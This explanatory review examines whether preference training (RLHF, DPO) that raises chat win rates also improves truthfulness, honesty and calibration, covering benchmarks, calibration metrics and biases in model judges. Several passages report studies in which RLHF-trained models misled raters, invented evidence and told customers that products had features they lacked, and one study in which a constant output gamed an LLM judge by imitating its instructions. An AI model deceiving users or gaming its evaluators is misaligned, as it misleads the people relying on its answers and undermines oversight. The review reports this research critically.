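# Does preference training that raises chat win rates also make language models more honest and better calibrated?

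## What is being trained, and how are win rates, honesty and calibration measured?

Preference optimization is a family of methods for training language models on judgments of which of two answers to the same prompt is better. It is one of the last stages in making a chatbot. The raters may be people or other models, and the developer trains the model to produce more answers like the ones they preferred. Developers also tend to evaluate the trained model by its win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers its answer to a competing answer.

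An answer can win a comparison because it is correct, clear, long, or close to what the reader already believed. People who rely on chatbots also need true answers, a model that does not simply agree with them, and confidence that gives some indication of accuracy. Whether training a model to win comparisons also improves these qualities is an empirical question, and the answer depends a good deal on how researchers measure each one.

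### From predicting text to winning comparisons

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the pipeline that most later work follows or simplifies. The team started with GPT-3, a base model that OpenAI had pretrained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of internet text. A base model has absorbed a lot of information but does not reliably do what a prompt asks. When asked in French for a short story about a frog who travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 returned three more writing prompts instead of a story.

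Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) fixes much of this. Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. For each of about 33,000 prompts, labelers then ranked four to nine answers from best to worst. The team split each ranking into pairs of answers and used them to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number.

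The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons, links these numbers to raters' choices. Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x. The probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If two responses have equal scores, the model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Each response gets a single score, which combines accuracy, tone, length and anything else that swayed the raters.

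Labelers for OpenAI's InstructGPT models agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of labelers outside their training set about 70% of the time. The team put helpfulness to the user first in the training data, but asked labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

The last step trains the SFT model to score highly on the reward model. OpenAI used PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples answers, scores them and shifts probability toward those that scored well. With nothing to hold it back, this process drifts toward odd text that the reward model happens to overrate. The objective therefore includes a penalty for moving away from a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model π_ref:

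maximize: average r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer y. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the model's own answers. It is zero when the model and the reference model agree, and grows as their probabilities diverge. A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference model. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

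Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, built on the fact that this maximization problem has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The best model is the reference model with each answer's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. Suppose the reference model gives 60% to a correct answer and 40% to a wrong one that reads better, and the reward model scores the wrong one a point higher. The wrong answer's share rises to 64% with β = 1 and to more than 99.99% with β = 0.1. The formula has no separate term for truth, which affects the result only through the reference model and the weight, if any, that raters gave it.

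Rafailov and colleagues then turned the formula around. Solving it for the reward gives β · log(π*/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Inside the Bradley-Terry formula that term cancels, because both answers share the prompt, and what remains needs no reward model and no sampling during training. Let w be the answer the rater preferred and l the other one, and let h(y) = log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) measure how far training has raised an answer's probability. Direct preference optimization (DPO) minimizes, on average over the pairs,

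L = −log σ(β · h(w) − β · h(l)).

Each DPO training step raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other one, and does so more strongly when the model still ranks the pair wrongly. DPO applies the drift penalty only indirectly. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, point out that the penalty holds at the exact optimum but does not restrain the model during training, which makes DPO easier to overfit than PPO.

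Two variants of DPO recur in the experiments. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, dropped the reference model: their loss scores an answer by its average log-probability per token and requires the preferred answer to lead by a fixed margin. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, dropped the pairs: their method learns from single answers that someone has marked desirable or undesirable. (SimPO also has a β, but there it only scales the reward gap and does not penalize drift.)

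### Win rates and checkable instructions

Papers on these methods usually report one or more of three chat benchmarks, all of which use a strong language model as the judge.

AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions like those users type into a chatbot demo. The model under test and a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer each one. GPT-4 Turbo also acts as the judge, giving a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of those probabilities as a percentage, so the baseline scores 50% against itself. Longer answers can inflate this figure. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) prompted the baseline model to be concise and then to be as detailed as possible, and its win rate against its own standard answers rose from 22.9% to 64.3%. They then fitted a regression that predicts the judge's choice from which model answered,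 the difference in length, and the difficulty of the instruction. Setting the length term to zero gives the length-controlled win rate, which estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. With the same two prompts, it varied only from 41.9% to 51.6%.

Arena-Hard is more technical. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, filtered 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two anonymous models, down to 500 that demand specific knowledge or problem-solving. The judge first works out its own solution, then compares the tested answer with one from an older GPT-4 twice, swapping the order of the answers. MT-Bench, introduced by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, has 80 two-turn questions in eight categories such as writing, math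 and coding. Papers normally have the judge grade each answer alone from 1 to 10, so the result is a score rather than a win rate.

The benchmarks differ in how widely they separate the same models. Starting from one SFT version of Mistral-7B, a small open model, Meng and colleagues found that DPO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 8.4% to 15.1%, and SimPO raised it to 21.5%. The SFT, DPO and SimPO models scored 1.3%, 10.4% and 16.6% on Arena-Hard, and 4.8, 5.9 and 6.0 on MT-Bench. SimPO therefore led DPO by more than six percentage points on the first two benchmarks but by only 0.1 points on MT-Bench. The win rates are low partly because a 7-billion-parameter model was compared with versions of GPT-4, so a win rate is hard to interpret without knowing the opponent.

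Unlike these benchmarks, IFEval uses a program to check whether the answer obeyed the prompt, and it checks nothing else. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, wrote 541 prompts with 25 types of instruction that a short program can verify, such as a word limit, a required keyword or a ban on commas. A strict score applies the check to the raw answer, and a loose score ignores stray formatting or an opening line like "Sure, here it is". One prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink and sets a limit of 487 words, so even a wrong name would pass if the answer was short enough.

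Judged quality and instruction following can move in opposite directions. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for successive training stages of Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. DPO raised its AlpacaEval 2 score from 12.4 to 33.5 and its IFEval score from 72.8 to 81.1. Pyatkin and colleagues then trained the DPO model with rewards for meeting program-checked constraints, which raised IFEval to 92.2 but lowered AlpacaEval 2 to 21.3. They also added 58 unfamiliar constraints because IFEval had become too easy for strong models, and leading models such as GPT-4.1 scored below 50% on them. A newer benchmark, *ComplexIF* (2026), uses separate sets of tasks for program checks and for an LLM judge.

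### Truthfulness, honesty, sycophancy and calibration

TruthfulQA is a test of 817 short questions, many of which invite a popular misconception, such as the belief that coughing can effectively stop a heart attack.

An answer is truthful if it matches the facts, whatever went on inside the model, so "no" is truthful here and "yes" is not. "I have no comment" also counts as true on this test because it asserts nothing false. Researchers therefore often report a second score for answers that are both true and informative.

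An answer is honest if it matches what the model internally represents as true. If training has left the model representing the coughing story as true, then "yes" is false but honest. If the model represents the story as false and still answers "yes", perhaps because a company has instructed it to promote a course on coughing, the answer is dishonest. A true answer is also dishonest if the model represents the story as true but answers "no" because it was instructed to.

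Sycophancy appears only when the user expresses a view. For example, a model might answer "no" when asked whether a technique helps people survive a heart attack, but "yes, you're right" when the user mentions having survived one that way. The facts are the same in both prompts, and only the user's opinion has changed the answer.

Calibration has to be measured over many questions. A model's 80% confidence is well calibrated if about 80% of the answers it gives at that confidence are right. Calibration is also separate from accuracy, because a model that is right only half the time is perfectly calibrated if it always reports 50% confidence.

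Honesty is the hardest of these to measure because it requires some access to what the model represents as true. Ouyang and colleagues saw no way to get that access, so they measured truthfulness instead. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) elicits the model's belief, then puts the model under pressure to lie and counts how often it contradicts that belief. The benchmark has over 1,500 hand-curated examples in six categories, including requests to invent statistics and to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods, according to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025). The elicited belief is itself an answer from the model, so it is still indirect evidence about the model's internals. But the method does separate lying from error, which Ren and colleagues say many supposed tests of honesty fail to do because they measure accuracy.

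### Scoring confidence

A calibration score requires a confidence level for each answer and a judgment of whether the answer is right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, list three sources for the confidence. The first is the probabilities the model assigns to the words of its answer. The second is the confidence the model states in words or numbers. The third is the model's behavior, meaning whether it hedges or refuses to answer. A model can be well calibrated in its token probabilities and poorly calibrated in its stated confidence, or the reverse, and users normally see only the text, not the token probabilities.

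Three scores are common:

- Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers.
- The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better.
- AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half.

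If a model gives five answers with confidence 0.9 and five with confidence 0.6, and three in each group are right, accuracy is 0.6 in both bins. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.3 in the first bin and 0 in the second. Each bin holds half the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15.

To compute the Brier score, a right answer at 0.9 confidence adds 0.01 and a wrong one adds 0.81, while at 0.6 they add 0.16 and 0.36. The total is 3 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81 + 3 × 0.16 + 2 × 0.36 = 2.85, so the average over the ten answers is 0.285.

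AUROC compares each of the six right answers with each of the four wrong ones, which makes 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 6 pairs, the lower in 6, and the same in 12. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (6 + 12/2)/24 = 0.5, so this model's confidence was no better than chance at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

Two other imaginary models with the same accuracy, six right out of ten, show why one score is not enough:

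| Model | Confidence pattern | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The example above | 0.15 | 0.285 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.6 on every answer | 0 | 0.240 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.9 on the six right answers, 0.8 on the four wrong ones | 0.38 | 0.262 | 1.0 |

Model B gets a perfect ECE by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer, which doesn't help a user tell right answers from wrong ones. Model C gives every right answer higher confidence than every wrong one, but its confidence in the wrong ones is far too high. AUROC does not measure this because it depends only on the ranking. ECE also depends on how the researcher chooses the bins, and putting all of C's answers into one bin lowers its ECE from 0.38 to 0.26. The Brier score penalizes both B's uninformative confidence and C's overconfidence. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is best when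 the stated probability equals the true one.

All three scores require answers that can be marked right or wrong, as in multiple-choice and short-answer questions. In open-ended chat, such as AlpacaEval 2, many different answers are acceptable, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe how to define both confidence and correctness there as unsolved. So win rates and calibration scores usually come from different sets of prompts, even for the same model.

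### What would count as transfer

A gain in win rate transfers to truthfulness, for example, if the training step that raised the win rate also raised the same model's truthfulness on questions outside the training data. A correlation across unrelated models is weaker evidence, since a larger model may win more comparisons and answer more questions correctly for reasons unrelated to preference data. Comparing the finished model with its base model measures the combined effect of SFT and preference optimization, so comparing it with its SFT model comes closer to isolating the preference step.

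The choice can reverse the result. Ouyang and colleagues ran their largest models on TruthfulQA with a prompt that included a few sample questions and told the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it was completely certain:

| Model (175 billion parameters) | True | True and informative |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, the base model | 43.8% | 24.2% |
| SFT | 85.2% | 20.6% |
| InstructGPT | 61.0% | 31.5% |

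InstructGPT scored 17 points higher than the base model on truthfulness but 24 points lower than the SFT model. The right-hand column explains much of the gap with the SFT model. Most of the SFT model's true answers were uninformative, and InstructGPT beat both baselines on answers that were both true and informative. Without the instruction about certainty, InstructGPT also beat both on truthfulness alone, scoring 71.2% against 28.4% for the base model and 51.5% for the SFT model. A claim such as "RLHF made the model more truthful" is hard to interpret without knowing the baseline, the prompt and how non-answers were treated.

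Even the SFT comparison did not isolate the effect of preference training. The SFT model in the table was trained on the demonstrations 16 times. InstructGPT started from a different SFT model, which was trained on them twice with some pretraining text mixed in, and its reinforcement learning stage added more pretraining text. A variant without pretraining text in the reinforcement learning stage scored 94.4% on the test where InstructGPT scored 61.0%.

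Open models have since made it easier to compare successive training stages. In the Tülu 3 scores from Pyatkin and colleagues, the DPO step nearly tripled the AlpacaEval 2 score. It raised the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that tests knowledge of many subjects rather than honesty, only from 65.9 to 68.7.

In other papers, it is less clear which model is the baseline. Meng and colleagues started half of their experiments from released chat models, which they labeled "SFT" while noting that these may already have been through RLHF. If so, those experiments measure the effect of a second round of preference training, and a flat result may only mean that the first round had already produced the change. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that with a good enough base model they could skip SFT before KTO, and in that case the base model is the right baseline.

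The SFT model is generally the better baseline for judging whether preference data help or harm, but the base model still matters for calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. However, comparing only the base model with the finished chatbot doesn't show which training stage did any damage. Even that comparison isn't publicly available for most current models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in the technical reports and model cards of nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

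## Do judges reward answers that are right, or answers that sound right?

A rater comparing two chatbot answers can see immediately which is longer, tidier and more confident, but checking which is correct may take a web search, a careful read of a long document, or some knowledge of Python. Raters who don't check choose based on the qualities they can see, and a model trained on their choices learns to produce those qualities whether or not the answer is right.

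### How a confident tone hides errors

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) measured how much factual errors count in an overall rating. Crowdworkers checked 900 article summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides for ten kinds of error. A separate group scored the same texts from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. In a regression of the scores on the errors, refusing a reasonable request lowered the score the most, and factual errors lowered it by much less.

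Raters also missed many of the errors. The researchers had five models write answers in several styles, using hidden instructions to sound authoritative and persuasive, for example, or cautious and uncertain. Crowdworkers then looked for factual errors, with instructions to use Wikipedia or Google, and the researchers checked a subset of the answers themselves. Leaving out refusals, they got these error rates:

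| Tone of the answer | Crowdworkers found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive answers had the most errors by the researchers' count and the fewest by the crowdworkers' count. The researchers checked only about 60 answers per style, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% could easily be chance. The researchers' and crowdworkers' counts differ by much more than that. Cautious answers probably contained fewer errors partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

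Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality scores. This doesn't prove that tone raised the scores, since good answers may also sound more assertive. But when Hosking and colleagues controlled the tone themselves, the cautious answers got the worst ratings. They also found that Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same level of rated quality. The two models differ in many other ways, so they call this preliminary evidence that RLHF adds assertiveness. Command's scores suggest that an answer can rate well without sounding as assertive.

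A rater's overall impression of an answer can also affect how factual they judge it to be. Crowdworkers who saw an answer next to the wrong prompt marked it as less factual, even though they had been told to judge the facts regardless of the prompt.

### Length, formatting and a judge that can be hacked

Human raters in the same study preferred longer answers until the answers became repetitive. AlpacaEval's designers initially did not correct for length because the people whose preferences they were imitating had the same bias. Model judges may favor long answers even more than humans do. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites earlier findings that they do, and that fake references and rich formatting sway both human and model judges.

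Dubois and colleagues' length correction changed the AlpacaEval rankings considerably. One version of GPT-4, whose answers were about a third shorter than the baseline's, rose from a 23.6% win rate to 38.1%. The biggest drops in rank were among open models trained with RLHF, which fits the idea that their developers had, perhaps unintentionally, optimized for length. The correction also raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98.

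That is good evidence that the corrected score predicts human votes better. It is weaker evidence about truth, because Arena visitors are biased too. Dubois and colleagues note that they may focus on surface features rather than harder-to-measure qualities such as factual accuracy. The correction also removes only the effect of length, so a wrong answer with an invented citation keeps any advantage the citation gives it.

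A model can get a high win rate with answers that aren't good and don't even sound good. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reports an 86.5% length-controlled win rate for a "null model" that returned the same text to every prompt. The text imitated the layout of the judge's instructions, so the judge evaluated a fake comparison instead of the real one. Constant answers that only praised themselves won less than 1% of comparisons. The attack therefore exposed a security flaw in the judge, but it provides little evidence about which ordinary answers the judge prefers.

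### Model judges on polished errors and hedged truths

An honest model should say when it is unsure, but in 2024 doing so could make it lose a comparison. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) describes a test in which judges received a question, a reference answer and a model's answer, and had to mark the model's answer right or wrong. When the researchers added phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" to correct answers from GPT-4 without changing their content, the accuracy of a small judge, Llama 3 8B, fell from 95.0% to 47.8%. The accuracy of a larger judge, Llama 3 70B, fell only from 94.8% to 91.8%.

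The small judge also rejected 87.2% of wrong answers when they were hedged, up from 46.8%. So hedging mostly made it reject more answers, whether right or wrong. In a further test, adding hedges to a stronger model's answers switched over 30% of the judges' preferences to a weaker model. Human judges did not show this bias against hedging.

Newer judges do much better on tone. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, tested three of them on pairs in which one answer was right and the other wrong. For each kind of bias they took 500 questions and had a model rewrite the answers so that the wrong one looked better. In the test of confident wording, for example, the wrong answer claimed that something was "definitively established", while the right one used phrases like "it is possible that". The judges picked the right answer this often:

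| What favored the wrong answer | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident wording, against a hedged right answer | 99.0% | 92.4% | 92.8% |
| Professional formatting, against plain text | 97.6% | 95.2% | 91.2% |
| Invented citations and jargon | 78.8% | 71.2% | 51.0% |
| Invented citations and jargon, after a warning about this bias | 90.6% | 82.8% | 74.8% |

Invented citations reduced Gemma to roughly the 50% that guessing would give. Claude dropped 20 points from the wording test to the citation test, but both used questions from TruthfulQA, so ignorance of the facts is unlikely to explain the drop.

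Warning Claude about this bias beforehand fixed 62 of its 106 mistakes, while having it critique its own verdicts for the bias afterward fixed only 28. In the critiques, Claude typically recognized that the citation was fabricated and the claim was false, but still judged the verdict unbiased because the wrong answer was relevant to the question. Yin and colleagues used factual questions with unambiguous answers, and I would not expect judges to do as well when they don't know the answer.

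The problem remains even when a judge is asked only about facts. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 70B judge each quality by its own criteria and compared its verdicts with those of expert annotators. The model and the experts agreed 98.4% of the time on safety but only 77.6% on factuality. The researchers suggest that higher win rates in earlier work might partly reflect better style or conciseness.

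### Training against hurried raters

A judge's bias matters more in training than in a single comparison, because training pushes the model toward whatever the judge overrates. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF made models better at two tasks or only better at convincing people.

In the first task, reading comprehension, the model received a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. In the second, programming, the model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests, 34 on average.

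The team used Llama 2 7B for reading and DeepSeek-Coder 7B for programming, and trained each model with SFT and then PPO. For reading, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of arguments about similar passages and one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. They didn't have enough human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This imitated the raters in a pilot study, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The programming reward had a correlation of 0.59 with raters' verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between raters.

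New raters then judged outputs from before and after RLHF, without knowing which were which. On the reading task, 35 people experienced in this kind of work had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. On the programming task, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes and could run the program on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Raters' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before → after |
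|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

True accuracy barely improved in any of the three experiments. The last column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so raters accepted more wrong outputs on the same questions after RLHF. They also put in no less effort. Raters on the reading task used the full three minutes for both versions, and those on the programming task spent slightly longer on the programs the model wrote after RLHF.

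The outputs show how RLHF made the reading model's errors harder to catch. Before RLHF, the model sometimes defended one answer and then argued for the other, which made its errors easier to notice. Afterward, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more plausible. It made up economic statistics to defend a wrong answer about open-access journals, and a rater cited them as a reason to agree.

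After RLHF, the programs became more tangled, so raters relied more on running tests. One wrong program passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The pre-RLHF model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its clearer structure made the error easy to find.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll seriously challenge these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They reviewed the original code and concluded that major bugs may explain a significant portion of the findings. They argue that the bugs made the training setup unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They do not dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

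The criticism is mainly about how the models came to produce misleading outputs. Raters still accepted more of those outputs, so the study shows that wrong answers can become more convincing while accuracy stays flat. It is much weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect, and its percentages are a poor estimate of the effect's size in a properly working setup.

### Separating what a model believes from what it claims

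Wen and colleagues measured whether outputs were correct, but not whether a model that gave a wrong answer had the facts wrong or had them right and claimed something else. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these two cases in *Machine Bullshit*. Their title comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speaking with indifference to truth.

To estimate a model's belief in a statement, they asked about it in a multiple-choice question and read the probability p of the token for "true". They then recorded the model's claim to the user as y = 1 if it asserted the statement and y = 0 if it denied it. Over many statements, the Bullshit Index is

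BI = 1 − |r(p, y)|,

where r is the correlation between belief and claim. Suppose a model gives four statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it asserts the first two and denies the others, r is 0.99 and the index is 0.01. If it asserts only the first and last, r is 0 and the index is 1, because its claims have no linear relation to its beliefs. A model that asserted only the last two would be lying consistently, and its index would again be 0.01. The index therefore measures indifference to truth, and the sign of r is needed to tell sincerity from lying.

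The main experiment used a simulated shop. The assistant had private information about three products, while the customer could see only their prices and asked for a particular feature, such as an OLED screen. For the cheapest product, the researchers varied whether the assistant's information listed the feature, ruled it out or left it unspecified. Llama 3 8B told customers that the product had the feature this often:

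| Information given to the model | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Llama 2 7B changed in a similar way. After RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction, more than 80% of answers got the top rating, but the Bullshit Index rose by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the models had become more "uncommitted" to reporting the facts than confused about them. By the definitions used for honesty and truthfulness, this is a loss of both. As in the MASK benchmark, though, the belief estimate is only indirect evidence of what the models believe.

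Many of the new answers paltered, meaning they misled customers without stating anything false, for example by praising a fund's past returns while leaving out its high risk. Paltering rose by 57.8% in the shop, and claims without evidence rose by 55.6%. Paltering also became more harmful to customers. In a regression of the value they got from their purchases, the loss associated with paltering grew from 0.49 to 0.89.

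The effects were much smaller in 2,400 scenarios covering 100 other assistant roles, where four kinds of misleading language each rose by about 8 to 10%. Both the trained models and the shop scenarios came from the team's earlier work, so the large effect in the shop may partly reflect training on similar tasks.

### Small models, weak raters and hard tasks

Both studies trained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, far smaller than leading chatbots. A stronger model knows more, so it could often please a rater by giving the right answer, but it could also be better at defending a wrong one. Neither study shows which effect is larger. Liang and colleagues measured an index close to 1 for GPT-4o, but had no version from before preference training for comparison, so RLHF may not be the cause.

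The raters are easier to criticize, because Wen and colleagues gave them three minutes to read a 5,000-token passage that would take most adults around a quarter of an hour. They reply that the ratings companies use often come from anonymous users who spend perhaps a minute on a comparison. One of their reward models for the reading task also learned from people who had no time limit, and raters' acceptance of wrong answers still rose by 24 points. But the people who judged the final outputs always worked under a time limit. Wen and colleagues did not test more or less capable raters, and say that this would be worth doing.

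Errors were also hard to spot in these tasks. In the shop, customers could not check the assistant's claims before buying. This makes the studies a poor guide to the average chat prompt, where anyone can spot a bad joke or a clumsy email. They are more relevant to questions about medicine, law or unfamiliar code, where people ask a chatbot because they can't easily judge the answer themselves.

### When a win requires a correct answer

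A simple calculation shows how much checking matters. Suppose a plain correct answer competes with a polished wrong one. The judge checks the facts in a fraction c of comparisons and then always picks the correct answer. In the rest, the judge picks the polished answer 80% of the time. The correct answer wins

c + 0.2(1 − c)

of the comparisons. If the judge checks a quarter of them, the correct answer wins 40%, and training on those verdicts favors the wrong answer. If the judge checks half, the correct answer wins 60%. The break-even point is 37.5%, and it would be higher for a judge more easily swayed by polish.

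The check also has to cover what matters. In the programming experiment, a program could pass the two easiest tests and still be wrong. A judge can also make mistakes when it has the evidence it needs. The small Llama judge had a reference answer and still rejected about half of the correct answers that expressed doubt.

The same can happen to a judge that gathers its own evidence. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes a judge that inspected a database migration and confirmed that all 200 rows had moved. It scored the work 0.99 when it saw no outside comment, but 0.70, a failing verdict, when it was shown a false assessment attributed to an expert.

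Wen and colleagues also tried rewarding the model for being correct, which meant making the right choice in the reading task and passing every test in the programming task. Accuracy rose, and raters' acceptance of wrong outputs increased far less than under the original rewards. Chandna and colleagues criticized the code from this project, so this experiment needs replication too.

Human approval rose only slightly or fell. In the reading task, the reward depended only on which answer the model chose, not on how well it argued, so the explanations were often unconvincing and raters tended to say they were unsure. A model trained this way could be right more often than one that argued better and still lose comparisons to it.

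## Do models that win more comparisons give more truthful answers?

Two studies from 2024 reached opposite conclusions. Meng and colleagues found that preference training raised win rates and, in most cases, scores on TruthfulQA, sometimes by more than ten percentage points. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024) found that RLHF and DPO lowered truthfulness on the same test by an average of 25%. The two teams used different training data, baselines and scoring, which probably explains most of the conflict. Later experiments mostly agree with Meng and colleagues, but they also show that a large gain in win rate can come with little or no gain in truthfulness.

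### What a TruthfulQA score means

Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans wrote TruthfulQA in 2021 and kept many of its questions because GPT-3 got them wrong. The test covers popular misconceptions much more than the obscure names, dates and figures that chatbots sometimes invent.

Ouyang and colleagues let their models answer in their own words, so someone had to judge the answers. Most later papers use multiple choice because it is cheaper. Li and colleagues showed the model four or five options and asked it to pick the correct one. Meng and colleagues followed the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by Hugging Face. Its software calculates the probability the model assigns to each of several true and false reference answers, without asking it to choose one. The score is the true answers' share of the total probability.

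Suppose a model gives two true answers probabilities of 0.03 and 0.01, and two false ones 0.05 and 0.01. The true answers have 0.04 of the total 0.10, so the score is 40%. If training raises the true answers to 0.04 and 0.02, the score becomes 0.06/0.12, or 50%, but the most probable answer is still the false one at 0.05. A model can therefore gain ten points in this format without changing the answer a user reads.

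Multiple choice also allows shortcuts. In January 2025, Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja showed in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% accuracy without seeing the questions, using only patterns in how the answer options relate to each other. Evans and two colleagues then released a revised version of TruthfulQA with one true and one false option per question. Models scored very similarly on both versions, which suggests that models at the time weren't using the shortcut. Evans and his colleagues still recommended the new version because later models might use it.

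### Why two studies of the same test disagreed

Meng and colleagues applied nine training methods to each of four starting models. Of the 36 models they produced, 33 beat their starting model on TruthfulQA. The three exceptions were all trained from Mistral 7B Instruct, a released chat model that already scored 66.8%. Li and colleagues, however, found that truthfulness was lower after both PPO and DPO in the original Llama 7B and three sizes of Pythia, a family of open research models.

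| | Meng and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | UltraFeedback prompts, with AI-rated answers | Anthropic's HH conversations, with human choices |
| Starting models | Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, after SFT or as released chat models | Pythia 1.4B, 2.8B and 6.9B, and Llama 7B |
| Baseline | The model just before preference training | The model before SFT |
| Scoring | Probability of reference answers | Accuracy when asked to pick an option |

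The choice of baseline matters most. Li and colleagues tested their models before SFT, after SFT and after preference training, and found that SFT caused most of the 25% fall. Measuring from the SFT model, as Meng and colleagues did, would have left out most of it. The 25% fall therefore measures the effect of the whole procedure, not of learning from comparisons alone.

The 25% is also probably a relative change, because Li and colleagues describe a rise in a bias score from below 0.4 to above 0.8 as a 150% increase. Guessing among four or five options gives 20 to 25% accuracy, so a small model that started near that level would drop only five or six percentage points if it lost a quarter of its accuracy. Li and colleagues call the decrease slight when describing their chart.

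The data probably account for some of the remaining difference. In Anthropic's HH dataset, crowdworkers chose the more helpful or more harmless of two replies written by a language model. For SFT, Li and colleagues trained their models to imitate the preferred replies, which can still contain false claims. They found a similar problem with toxic language. The preferred replies still contained some, and SFT made the models slightly more toxic. The pairwise step then reduced toxicity because the rejected replies were usually more toxic. The same could happen with falsehoods, although Li and colleagues did not test this.

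UltraFeedback gives truth more weight, because GPT-4 rated each answer on four qualities, two of which were truthfulness and honesty. Meng and colleagues were surprised by the gains on TruthfulQA and guessed that the data contained examples that emphasize truthfulness. However, the original UltraFeedback release took some of its prompts from TruthfulQA, and other groups later published copies without them. Unless a team has checked for this overlap, a gain on TruthfulQA after training on UltraFeedback may partly reflect practice on the test questions.

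Li and colleagues expected larger models to show the same decline. The later experiments on Llama 3 and Qwen3 don't support that prediction, but they also used different data and a different baseline, so they don't isolate the effect of size.

### A higher win rate does not mean a bigger gain in truthfulness

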